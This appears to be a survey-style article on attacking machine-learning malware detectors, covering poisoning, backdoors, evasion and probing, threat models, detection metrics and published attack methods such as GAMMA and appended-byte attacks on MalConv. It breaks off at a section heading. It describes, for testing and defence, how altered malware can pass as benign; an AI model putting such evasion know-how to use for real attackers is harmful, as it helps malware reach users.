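# Attacks on machine-learning malware detectors: altered samples, poisoned training data and probing

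## How learned malware detectors work and where an attacker's files enter

Malware is software written to do harm, such as spyware and ransomware. Antivirus products have traditionally recognised it by signatures, rules that analysts write by hand to match a small family of known malicious programs. Signatures tend to miss a new program even when it does the same thing as an old one. Because millions of new samples appear every day, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, considered malware detection a natural use of machine learning. Developers gather many programs, label each one malicious or benign, and fit a model that separates the two groups. If the fit is good, the model also classifies unlabelled programs correctly.

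Besides the model, a detector includes a feature extractor, which turns a file into numbers, and a threshold above which a score counts as malicious. An attacker can target any of these parts. Malware authors also write the malicious samples in the training data, an advantage that few other attackers of machine-learning systems have.

*On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides a detector's life into four stages: building a dataset, extracting features, creating the model, and deploying it. Following one file through these stages is the easiest way to see where an attacker can intervene.

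### Collection and labels

VirusTotal is a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners on each uploaded file and returns every scanner's verdict. Anyone can submit a file, by hand or by script. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the results go to the submitter and to the companies behind the scanners, which use them to improve their systems. Paying customers may get the file itself.

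Public training sets come from the same stream. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a collection of 3.2 million files, by listing the files that first reached VirusTotal on each day from September 2023 to December 2024. From each week, they randomly drew a fixed number of files for each combination of file type and label (for example, 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign 32-bit Windows programs) and discarded near-duplicates. None of these rules depends on who uploaded the file.

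The program now needs a label, which takes far more time and skill to assign than labeling a photograph as a cat or a dog. Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst can spend more than ten hours on a single binary. Even at one hour per file, one analyst would need about 1,300 working years to label the 2.6 million files in EMBER2024's training set. Developers therefore use antivirus labels, which they derive from the verdicts of one or more antivirus engines.

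VirusTotal does not decide whether a file is malicious, as *Maat* (2020) points out, so developers must choose how many scanners have to flag a file before they label it malicious. Drebin, an Android detector from 2014, required two out of ten. The original EMBER dataset of 2018 required more than 40 for a malicious label and none for a benign one. EMBER2024 requires five scanners with no known business ties to each other for a malicious label. It also requires zero detections for a benign label, and it leaves out files that fall in between.

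A strict rule gives cleaner labels but an easier test set, because it removes the disputed files; EMBER's creators called their own 2018 dataset relatively "easy". The timing of the scans also matters. Joyce and colleagues had every apparently benign file rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared, and found 6,315 that no scanner had flagged at first but that later met the rule for malware. A developer who relied on the first day's verdicts would have trained on those files as examples of harmless software, even though no attacker had interfered with the labelling.

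### Three ways of describing a file

The extractor can use static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines a file without running it, which is fast and allows a verdict before the program has done anything. However, it struggles with concealed content. Many malware authors pack their programs, compressing or encrypting most of the content so that it is unpacked only at run time. Packing alone is weak evidence of malware, because many legitimate developers do it too. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an instrumented environment, or sandbox, and records what it does. This takes far more computing, and some malware detects the sandbox and hides its malicious behavior while inside. Some developers combine the two methods, which takes still more computing, but He and colleagues find that static analysis predominates. Drebin, EMBER and MalConv, the three detectors that researchers most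 often attack as examples of their type, all use static analysis.

Drebin checks Android apps. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, extract eight sets of text strings from an app's manifest (the file in which it declares what it needs) and from its code: requested permissions, for example, or calls to sensitive functions, or network addresses. Across their data this gave roughly 545,000 distinct features, each either present in an app or absent. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, then gives each feature s a weight w_s. The score of an app x is a plain sum over the features it contains:

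f(x) = Σ w_s, for all s in x; the app counts as malicious if f(x) > t.

Here t is the threshold. An analyst can see from the weights why the detector flagged an app. In a family of malware that sent text messages to premium numbers, the permission to send messages contributed 0.84 to the score on average. Features with negative weights are a weakness, because they lower the score whatever else the app does. Drebin detected 94% of malware while flagging 1% of benign apps. However, Arp and colleagues split their apps at random, so the training data could include apps newer than those in the test. When they withheld a whole malware family from training, Drebin had difficulty detecting it.

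EMBER refers to a dataset, a feature format and an accompanying model, all for Windows programs. The format, defined in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), has eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the file's structure: general properties such as size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and the file's sections. The other three need no parsing: how often each byte value occurs, how disordered the bytes are in different stretches of the file, and statistics on readable text. Because a program can import any number of functions under any names, a hashing step assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots, so the result is always a list of 2,351 numbers (2,568 in the 2024 version). The model consists of 100 small decision trees, fitted one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model has aged but remains a standard target.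 For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data.

Raff and colleagues built MalConv, a neural network that takes the raw bytes of a whole program, up to about two million, instead of hand-made features. It first replaces each byte with a short learned vector, because the numerical distance between two byte values doesn't indicate how similar their meanings are. Then 128 filters scan the file in windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file. The final layers turn those 128 values into a verdict.

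MalConv keeps the maximum responses because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order, and because malicious code may be a small insertion in an otherwise ordinary program, where averaging would obscure it. As a result, at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes, supply the maximum responses for any one file. Anderson and Roth found that the two designs performed similarly on EMBER's test files. With fewer than 1% of benign files flagged, EMBER's trees caught 98.2% of malware and MalConv caught 97.3%.

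All three models learn whatever features distinguish the malicious training files from the benign ones, even if those features have nothing to do with malice. Researchers often used to take their benign examples from a fresh installation of Windows. Raff and colleagues report that models trained this way learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" and did badly on other data. Anderson and Roth tested a freely available classifier that critics suspected of the same fault. It flagged 53% of the benign files in their own test set as malicious, though outdated training data may have been part of the cause. A poisoning attack deliberately causes the kind of mistake that arose here by accident from how the training files were collected.

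### Threshold, deployment and retraining

The model gives the uploaded program a score, and the detector labels the program malicious if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold catches more malware but raises the false positive rate, the share of benign files labeled malicious. With a threshold of 0.871, EMBER's 2018 model caught about 93% of malware and kept the false positive rate under 0.1%. When a 1% rate was allowed, it caught 98.2%. On a million benign files, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%. Arp and colleagues considered 1% acceptable for a phone whose owner installs a few dozen apps, while Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need less than 0.1%. An evasion result is therefore hard to interpret if the threshold isn't reported, since the same altered file can evade detection at one threshold and be caught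 at another.

Some detectors run on a central server and others on the user's device. Drebin's developers trained it offline and sent only the finished model, about 280 kilobytes, to the phone, where it took ten seconds on average to check an app. Running on the phone keeps the user's apps private, but it also gives a copy of the model to everyone who installs the detector, including attackers.

Concept drift, the change over time in malware and benign software, makes an older detector less accurate, though not always quickly. Joyce and colleagues trained a model of EMBER's type on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12, and it still caught 94.5% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. It did worse on families absent from the training data and on the 6,315 malicious files that every scanner had missed at first. It gave a randomly chosen benign file a higher malware score than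 a randomly chosen one of these files about 5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for malware in the ordinary test. Nobody had designed these files to evade this particular model, so they are evidence about hard-to-detect malware in general and only indirectly about deliberate evasion.

Developers respond by monitoring the detector and retraining it with newly confirmed malware added to the database. A file submitted for classification may therefore later become training data.

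### Where the attacks enter

Poisoning happens during collection and labelling, when the attacker corrupts the samples or labels that developers use to train the detector, and so changes the resulting model. Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* that poisoning gets less scrutiny than evasion because people consider attackers unlikely to have access to training data. This seems too optimistic for malware, because the attacker does not need to break into a developer's storage when the developer collects from a service that accepts files from anyone. The attacker is still hindered by having no control over which files are randomly drawn, which are removed as near-duplicates, and what verdicts the scanners give, unless the attacker can sway those verdicts too.

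A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the detector err whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker usually installs it by planting files that carry the trigger in the training data, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with benign software. The attacker later adds the trigger to malware. The detector can perform normally on files without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

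In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious program until a trained, deployed detector labels it benign. The altered program must still run. Drebin's developers foresaw both evasion and poisoning in 2014. They warned that an attacker could lower an app's score by adding benign features, and they recommended cleaning the training data and retraining often.

In probing, the attacker submits files to the deployed detector and observes the verdicts or scores to learn how it classifies files. Attackers sometimes use these results to train a surrogate, an imitation of the detector on which they can prepare evasion without the developer seeing. Aryal and colleagues call probing an exploratory attack.

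Some texts speak of "poisoning the test data", and the phrase causes confusion. In machine learning, test data often means any input that reaches a model after training. Aryal and colleagues, for instance, contrast the poisoning of training data with "test data manipulation" through evasion. Somebody who talks of poisoned test data usually means evasion, then, which changes the input and leaves the model intact. Delete the altered file and the detector is exactly what it was before. After real poisoning, deleting the planted files from the database repairs nothing until the developer trains a new model. Tests have to respect the difference. A finished detector is all one needs to measure evasion, whereas a test of resistance to poisoning has to include the training. (An attacker could also plant files in the benchmark that developers use for evaluation. The model would again stay intact,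 and its measured accuracy would be wrong.)

He and colleagues assign each attack to the earliest stage it contaminates, because they reason that developers would rather stop a risk where it enters. Poisoning and backdoors therefore belong to stage 1, even though the damage appears only at stage 4. Stage 2 covers attempts to defeat the extractor, such as packing, other ways of disguising code, and sandbox detection. They found no attack specific to malware detectors at stage 3, though they consider malicious code in the training software or tampered hardware possible. Stage 4 covers evasion of the trained model and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it.

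A detector can label both a packed program (stage 2) and a program with added benign features (stage 4) "benign", and a tester who cares about the outcome will count both as evasion. The distinction is mainly useful for choosing a repair, since better unpacking addresses the extractor and a more robust model may not.

### What each attack damages

Security engineers sort harm under three headings. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity that data and results stay correct, and availability that the system stays usable. He and colleagues apply these headings to each part of a detector and to its output:

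| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | leak of training files | poisoning, including backdoors | corruption that blocks up-to-date data |
| Feature extractor | leak of the extraction method | disguised features | blocked analysis |
| Model | theft of structure or parameters | hijacking of the model | none specific to detectors |
| Verdict | none, since users see it anyway | malware labelled benign | benign files labelled malicious |

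False alarms count as a loss of availability because a detector that keeps flagging legitimate software becomes unusable in practice. An attacker can try to cause them by poisoning the training data. He et al. found only one early work on this kind of poisoning, from 2014, and think the threat should be studied again.

The review covers 33 attacks and 26 defences, and most of both concern integrity, above all malware that passes as benign. It calls confidentiality "systematically underrepresented", and its table of 59 works lists only one under that heading, an attack that Rigaki and Garcia published in 2023. The review started from papers in six leading security venues between 2019 and 2024 and followed their references, so it measures what researchers publish, and attackers may well have other priorities. The gap also matters for integrity, because an attacker can practise evasion on a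 stolen or imitated model. The review found no defence that cleans the dataset at stage 1, and none of the 26 defences had been evaluated on a real-world system.

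## Setting up the test: attacker, valid changes and measures

A detector that withstands an attacker who can submit only ten files may fail against one who has a copy of the model, so a tester has to describe the attacker before measuring anything. For a malware detector, this description, called a threat model, should cover the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes, query budget (how many files the attacker may submit) and influence over training.

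### Writing the threat model

The goal is the error the attacker wants to cause. In most evasion tests, it is a benign verdict on malware that the detector would otherwise catch. An attacker who wants false alarms on legitimate software needs a different test. It also helps to state how convincing the benign verdict must be. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, attacked Android detectors with two versions of the goal. In one, the altered app only had to cross the detection threshold. In the other, its score had to lie well inside the range of ordinary benign apps, where a small shift of the threshold would not expose it.

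The tester must also name the target, because a commercial product usually contains more than one detector. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the product checks a file against signatures, passes it to a static model, and runs it in a sandbox only if the static model's score falls between two thresholds. An altered file whose score drops from "malicious" to this middle range hasn't evaded the product yet, but it requires a sandbox run, and many such files could slow the whole system. Academic researchers have mostly attacked models in isolation, so their success rates don't carry over directly to layered products.

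Pierazzi and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs and may have a rough idea of its features, for example that it uses static analysis. Attackers between these extremes know the feature set, collect similar training files and build a surrogate model.

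The term "black-box" covers attackers with different levels of access. The attacker in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) sees only the verdict, benign or malicious, while the one in *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026) also sees the score. Seeing the score is a big advantage because the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of the detector a test should give the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues assume full knowledge, following the principle in cryptography that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. McFadden and colleagues do the same when they test hardened detectors. Defenders have complete access to their own models, and if a black-box attack fails, it is unclear whether the model is robust or the attacker missed a weakness. He and colleagues object that strong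 assumptions about knowledge make many attacks on malware detectors impractical, especially backdoors. White-box tests are therefore better for finding weaknesses, and black-box tests for estimating how hard it is for an outsider to exploit them. For a detector that runs on users' devices, the white-box assumption is plausible, since every user has a copy.

A test should list the permitted changes separately. McFadden and colleagues distinguish the changes available to an attacker from the strategy for choosing among them. If researchers introduce a new strategy together with a richer set of changes, a higher success rate may come entirely from the richer set. McFadden and colleagues therefore gave every attack they compared the same changes and the same access to the target. A tester who compares two detectors should do the same.

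The tester should state what each query returns and whether exploratory submissions count toward the query budget. Scano and colleagues allow 40 queries per app, including up to six that the attacker uses to find out which kinds of change matter. The tester should count queries to a surrogate separately, because the target's owner never sees them.

In a plain evasion test, the attacker has no influence over training. In a poisoning test, the tester must set the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker planted or altered. For EMBER2024's training set, a rate of 1% means 26,000 files. The tester must also decide who assigns the labels. In clean-label poisoning, every planted sample carries its correct label, so the attacker doesn't also need to fool the antivirus engines.

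Here are two filled-in threat models, both invented:

| | Evasion test | Poisoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a benign verdict on spyware that the detector now catches | a benign verdict from the next model on any malware with a chosen pattern |
| Knowledge | feature set and learning algorithm | feature set and the public part of the training data |
| Permitted changes | additions to the file, with its behaviour intact | additions to harmless programs, which must still run |
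| Query budget | 40 per sample, verdict only | none |
| Influence over training | none | 0.1% of training files, with labels from antivirus engines |

### Changed numbers without a working program

The feature space is the set of numerical descriptions that a model can receive, and the problem space is the set of actual programs. Suppose the extractor φ turns a program z into a list of numbers x = φ(z). A white-box attacker can often compute a change δ such that the model labels x + δ benign. But to infect anyone, the attacker needs a program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Such a program may not exist, or there may be no practical way to find it, a difficulty known as the inverse mapping problem.

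For malware that texts premium numbers, an attacker who edits only the list of features can lower Drebin's score by switching off the permission to send messages. But a real app without that permission can't send messages, so the malware would no longer work.

Switching features on is safer, because added code need not disturb the code already there. But a call to a new function needs valid arguments and supporting code, which may add other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the model receives x + δ + η. Side-effect features can raise or lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate the exact effect of these features in advance, but Scano and colleagues disagree in the case of Drebin, where they use string matching to predict which features a change will affect. Attacks on image classifiers mostly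 avoid the problem, because the attacker can set each pixel independently.

Feature-space tests can still be informative. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack also exists under the constraints that real programs impose. So if a tester could prove that no permitted change to the feature values produces a benign verdict, no altered program would produce one either. But a successful change to the feature values doesn't guarantee a working program.

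A search that finds no evasive sample does not prove that none exists, and its constraints have to be the right ones. Pierazzi and colleagues consider the limit of 20 changed features in an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues unrealistic. They also tested Sec-SVM, a variant of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack did have to change more features, but it still evaded Sec-SVM. The altered apps were similar in size and other such statistics to those that evaded ordinary Drebin, so counting changed features had made the defence look stronger than it was.

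### Four conditions for a valid change

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions that an altered program must meet before it counts as a realistic attack.

The first is *available transformations*, which means the attacker must be able to make the change automatically, using methods the tester has listed. Their own attack, for instance, only adds code from benign apps to malware and never removes any.

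*Preserved semantics* means that the altered program still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically, so two programs count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a given set. A claim that altered malware "still works" is only as reliable as those tests. Pierazzi and colleagues designed the added code never to run, then checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. Scano and colleagues consider this kind of check much too weak.

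*Plausibility* means that the file would look genuine to a person inspecting it, which is hard to check automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues limited how many permissions each piece of added code could bring in, ruled out permissions that Android's documentation lists as dangerous, and compared the altered apps with benign ones on several statistics. Plausibility matters less in deployments where no analyst opens the file, because the file then only has to pass automated checks.

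The last condition is *robustness to preprocessing*. Before a file reaches the model, a defender might remove unused permissions or code that can never run, and an attack that relies on those parts will then fail. Formally, the condition is A(z′) = z′, where A is a preprocessing step and z′ is the altered program. This is stricter than most testers need, because the model may still classify the file as benign after preprocessing changes it. Testers can instead run the defender's preprocessing on each altered file and check whether it still evades detection.

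A problem-space attack is a search for the sequence of changes that lowers the malware score as far as possible while meeting all four conditions.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempted targets that the detector misclassifies as the attacker intended. It depends heavily on which attempts the tester counts.

Pierazzi and colleagues had 5,952 malicious apps in their test set. Ordinary Drebin caught 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. They attacked only the apps that each detector caught, which makes sense because malware that a detector already misses needs no disguise. They report a 100% success rate against both detectors, but this excludes every app on which their code-editing tool failed. The tool successfully modified 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting and 73.3% in the hardest. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in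 a research prototype, which they say don't affect whether the attack is possible in principle. That seems fair, but the lower figures are a better guide to how much malware an attacker could disguise with this tool.

The same counts also show that the defended detector missed more malware before anyone attacked it. Sec-SVM missed 31%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Drebin. A success rate calculated only on detected malware does not show this difference.

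Broken programs are another reason why a success rate can be too high. Take an invented example, in which 90% of altered samples evade the detector and, independently, 40% still function. The useful success rate is

0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, or 36%.

If 900 of 1,000 altered samples evade detection but only 360 of those still work, the attack's success rate falls from 90% to 36% when only working samples count. Scano and colleagues make the same kind of correction with measured rates, which lowers one earlier attack's success rate against Drebin from 84% to 48%.

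Multiplying the two rates is correct only if evasion and function are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. The samples that need the most changes to evade detection may also be the most likely to break. With the invented rates above, the true figure could be between 30% and 40%. It is better to run the functionality tests on the evading samples and count those that pass. Testing few samples also makes the result imprecise. If 20 out of 50 function, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

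### Counting detections and false alarms

An attack result means little without the detector's ordinary performance, because a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade. Four counts describe that performance: malware flagged (true positives, TP), malware missed (false negatives, FN), benign files flagged (false positives, FP) and benign files passed (true negatives, TN). The usual measures follow from them:

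| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of malware that the detector flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign files that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are correct |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | a single score that is high only if precision and recall both are |

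Precision depends on how common malware is. In another invented example, a detector receives one million files, of which 1% are malware. It detects 95% of the malware and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

- There are 10,000 malicious files, and the detector flags 9,500 of them.
- There are 990,000 benign files, and it flags 990 of them.

That makes 10,490 alarms, of which 90.6% are correct. If the false positive rate rises to 1%, there are 9,900 false alarms and more than half of all alarms are wrong, even though the detector still catches 95% of malware. Precision also depends on the share of files that are malware. If half of the million files were malware and the false positive rate were 0.1%, the same detector would produce 475,000 correct detections and only 500 false alarms, for a precision of 99.9%.

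People commit the base-rate fallacy when they look at the detection and false positive rates but forget how rare malware is. Researchers know this error well from network intrusion detection.

Testers also need many benign files to show that a false positive rate is low. With 1,000 benign files, a true rate of 0.1% produces one false alarm on average, and often none. A tester needs about 3,000 benign files without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

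### Realistic malware shares and dates

Test sets rarely have the same mix of malicious and benign files as the real world. An even split, as in EMBER2024's 32-bit Windows programs, is fine for measuring the detection rate and the false positive rate, but it overstates the precision and F1 a detector would have where malware is rarer.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic mixes and unrealistic dates had inflated published results on Android malware. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, repeated the work on a larger scale, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They propose three rules for a realistic test:

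- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the wild.

Kan and colleagues collected estimates of the share of malware among Android apps, which ranged from about 6% to 16%, and settled on 10%. They warn against applying that figure elsewhere, since malware is the majority in some settings, such as downloads of executable files. To measure the effect of a wrong share, they removed benign apps from the test set until 90% of it was malware. The F1 of one version of Drebin, which they had trained on a set that was also 90% malware, rose from 0.39 to 0.80. It caught the same proportion of malware as before, but the test set had far fewer benign apps for it to flag by mistake.

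Developers can still choose the share of malware in the *training* set. When Kan and colleagues raised it from 10% to 95%, Drebin's average recall over four years rose from 0.39 to 0.75, but false positives rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

The rule about dates addresses a more common mistake. Many researchers split their files at random or use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the files into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related variants, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set, which makes the rest easy to detect. In real use, the detector encounters families that did not exist during training.

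Kan and colleagues compared ten-fold cross-validation with training on samples from 2014 and testing on samples from the following four years. They kept malware at 10% of the samples throughout. Drebin's F1 score was 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 on the later samples. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, dropped from 0.84 to 0.36.

The dates account for only part of this drop. In cross-validation the models trained on nine-tenths of five years of apps, while in the other test they trained on a single year. Four years is also a very long time to leave a detector without retraining. Drebin's F1 averaged 0.72 in the first year after training and 0.14 in the last three months of the fourth year. The early figures are more relevant to a detector that developers retrain every few months, though the retraining also needs to be tested.

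Because one average can hide so much, Kan and colleagues compute performance month by month and summarise it as the area under time, or AUT. For a measure P with values P₁ to P_N in N successive periods,

AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (P_k + P_{k+1}) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

AUT is the average height of the curve that joins the monthly values, so a detector that stayed perfect throughout would have an AUT of 1. The length of the period can change which detector scores higher. Over 24 months, DeepDrebin had an AUT for F1 of 0.64 and Drebin 0.61. Over 48 months, the figures were 0.49 and 0.50. The earlier study had suggested that the performance of deep learning declines more slowly over time, but Kan and colleagues no longer think this holds in general.

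Mismatched dates between benign and malicious files cause a different error. If the malware is older than the benign apps, a model can separate them by checking for functions added to Android in between, and so learn an app's age instead of whether it is malicious. This doesn't always raise the detector's score. When Kan and colleagues mismatched the dates on purpose, Drebin's F1 was 0.30, below its score in the realistic test.

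A test of evasion can split its data into training and test sets at random or by date. Pierazzi and colleagues used a random split to isolate the effect of the attack. With a time-ordered split, they argue, they could not have told whether their changes had fooled the detector or the malware had simply evolved past it. McFadden and colleagues used time-ordered splits, which come closer to the risk in use because a real attacker faces a detector that is already ageing. A tester who uses a time-ordered split can partly separate the effect of the attack from that of ageing by reporting how much unaltered malware from the same months the detector misses.

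### What a test report must state

Another tester should be able to recalculate every rate from the report, so it needs counts as well as percentages. It must state:

- the target (a single model or a whole product), its version, the date of its last training and the threshold in use;
- the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes, query budget and influence over training, including what each query returned;
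- where the files came from, the dates of the training and test files, the share of malware in each set, the labelling rule and how many disputed files the tester discarded;
- the detection rate and false positive rate without any attack, and the precision at the share of malware expected in use;
- how many malicious files the detector already missed, how many the tester tried to alter, how many alterations failed, how many altered files evaded, and how many of those still worked;
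- which functionality tests the tester ran and on how many samples, and which preprocessing steps the altered files went through;
- the number of queries and changes per successful sample, with queries to a surrogate in a separate count;
- for a poisoning test, the poisoning rate, who assigned the labels, and the performance on ordinary files of models trained with and without the planted samples.

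## Testing with malware altered to look benign

Altered malware that evades the detector is useful to an attacker only if it still works. Researchers have usually checked the detector's verdict on every altered sample but the behaviour of only a few or none, so many published success rates are hard to trust.

### What the attacker minimises

Scano and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search over a list of permitted changes, all of which should leave the program's behaviour intact. Let z be the original malware and t a row of zeros and ones that records which changes the attacker makes. The function h applies those changes, φ extracts the features, and f gives the malware score. The attacker looks for the t that solves

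minimise f(φ(h(z, t))), with no more than λ changes.

Take a small invented detector that adds up feature weights, as Drebin does. It starts from a constant, the bias, of −1.5 and flags any program that scores above zero. A piece of malware has three features with weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so its score is

−1.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.0.

The attacker can't remove these features without breaking the malware, but can add four others that are common in benign programs:

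| Addition | Weight | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 3.0 |
| A | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| B | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Only the last addition changes the verdict, so an attacker limited to three changes fails even though the score has dropped by 90%. The threshold matters just as much. Three additions would be enough if the developer flagged only scores above 0.5, and even all four would fail if everything above −0.5 were flagged. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly flag every version of a sample that preserves its behaviour, in which case no algorithm can find an evasive one. With four possible additions, a tester can find out whether an evasive version exists by checking all 16 combinations, but with thousands of possible changes there are far too many combinations to check.

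The list of permitted changes can matter more than the quality of the search. Suppose the attacker could also disguise the feature whose weight is 2.0 so that the extractor no longer recognised it. The score would fall to 1.0, and addition A would bring it to −0.2, so the attacker would need two changes instead of four.

Side effects can have the opposite result. If the code needed for addition B also brought in a feature with a weight of 0.5, B would lower the score by only 0.3, and all four additions together would leave it at 0.2, which still counts as malicious. Scano and colleagues handle this with a table E that has a row for each feature and a column for each change. An entry is 1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 if it does neither. For a linear detector with weights w, the product wᵀE gives the net effect of each change on the score, including side effects,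 and the attacker picks the most useful changes. The method depends on an accurate table, which someone has to work out for each type of feature.

### Gradients, evolution and learned policies

A gradient measures how quickly the detector's score changes with each feature. In a linear detector the gradient is the list of weights, so the best additions are the same for every program that lacks them. In a neural network the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after each change or small group of changes. Computing the gradient requires the model itself or a surrogate, and a score that responds to small changes, which decision trees don't provide.

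Evolutionary search needs only the detector's answers. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, built an attack called GAMMA that adds content from benign programs to malware in places where it will never run. It minimises

F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + c × size(s), with no more than T queries.

Here x is the malware, s records how much of each piece of benign content the attacker adds, and ⊕ stands for adding it. The constant c sets how heavily F penalizes larger files, because an enormous file might look suspicious for its size alone. The search begins with random candidates. It keeps those with the lowest F, mixes them, alters a few at random and submits the results, then repeats these steps until it stops improving or runs out of queries.

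The search is harder when the attacker sees only the verdict. The toy detector returns "malicious" for 15 of the 16 combinations, so the attacker can't tell that A, B and C together come close to evading it. Demetrio and colleagues handle this by first adding a lot of benign content, then reducing it once a version evades detection. They report that hiding the score did not substantially reduce the attack's success.

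Both kinds of search start afresh with each piece of malware. A learned policy is a rule that the attacker trains on many samples and then applies to new ones. Its objective is an average:

minimise, over policies π, the mean of f(φ(h(z, π(z)))) across malware samples z.

In reinforcement learning, the policy picks one change at a time and receives a reward if the result evades detection. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) cites Gym-Malware, a 2018 system that did this with real Windows files. Other attacks train a network to generate all the changes at once. Most of the work then happens during training, and a new sample may need very few queries. But a policy that does well on average can do badly on a particular file, so its failure on that file is weaker evidence of the detector's robustness than the failure of a search devoted to the file.

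### From PDF keywords to Windows programs

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated evasion as a minimisation problem and tested the approach on PDF files. The detectors they attacked counted about 100 keywords that describe a document's structure. Adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts.

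Linear support vector machines that flagged 0.5% of benign files missed almost all malicious ones after the attack added five to ten keywords to each. It mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, because in a linear model the best change is the same at every step. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first because their scores barely changed across large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewarded resemblance to known benign files, many more attacks succeeded. A tester who had tried only the plain gradient search would have overestimated the networks' robustness. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, describes this work as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors could be evaded.

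In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked Android malware detectors. They trained neural networks on Drebin's data and allowed up to 20 additions to each malware app's list of features, all of them entries in the app's manifest. Depending on the network, 35% to 84% of the malware it had caught then passed as benign. Manifest entries are easy to add, so real apps with the altered features could plausibly be built, but Scano and colleagues count this as a feature-space attack because it did not involve building them.

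Windows programs seemed harder to alter because one wrong byte can stop them from running. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem by appending bytes to the end of the file, where the program doesn't use them. They attacked their own copy of MalConv and used its gradient to choose the bytes. With 10,000 added bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, 60% of 200 malicious files evaded detection, while random bytes had little effect.

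Some of that 60% may be malware that the network would have missed unaltered. Kolosnjaji and colleagues drew the 200 files at random from their malicious test files, and the network missed about 15% of such files on average before any attack. They also acknowledge that their smaller training set and shorter input may have made evasion easier. On the other hand, an attack elsewhere in the file might succeed more often, since MalConv's score depends much more on the early bytes than on those at the end. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) found that MalConv gives weight to parts of a file that don't indicate whether it is malicious, and that changing a few bytes could evade it with high probability.

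GAMMA removed the need for a gradient. It evaded both MalConv and a model of EMBER's type, again without changing any code that runs. Researchers were therefore altering real Windows files to evade detectors by 2018, and doing so in black-box attacks by 2020 at the latest.

Researchers still publish feature-space studies. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) altered sequences of function calls. With the larger of its training sets, the attack could be used on roughly 70% of samples, and 85% to 96% of the resulting sequences fooled the detector. Turning an altered sequence back into a program may be difficult, according to the study.

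### DroidBreaker against four Android detectors

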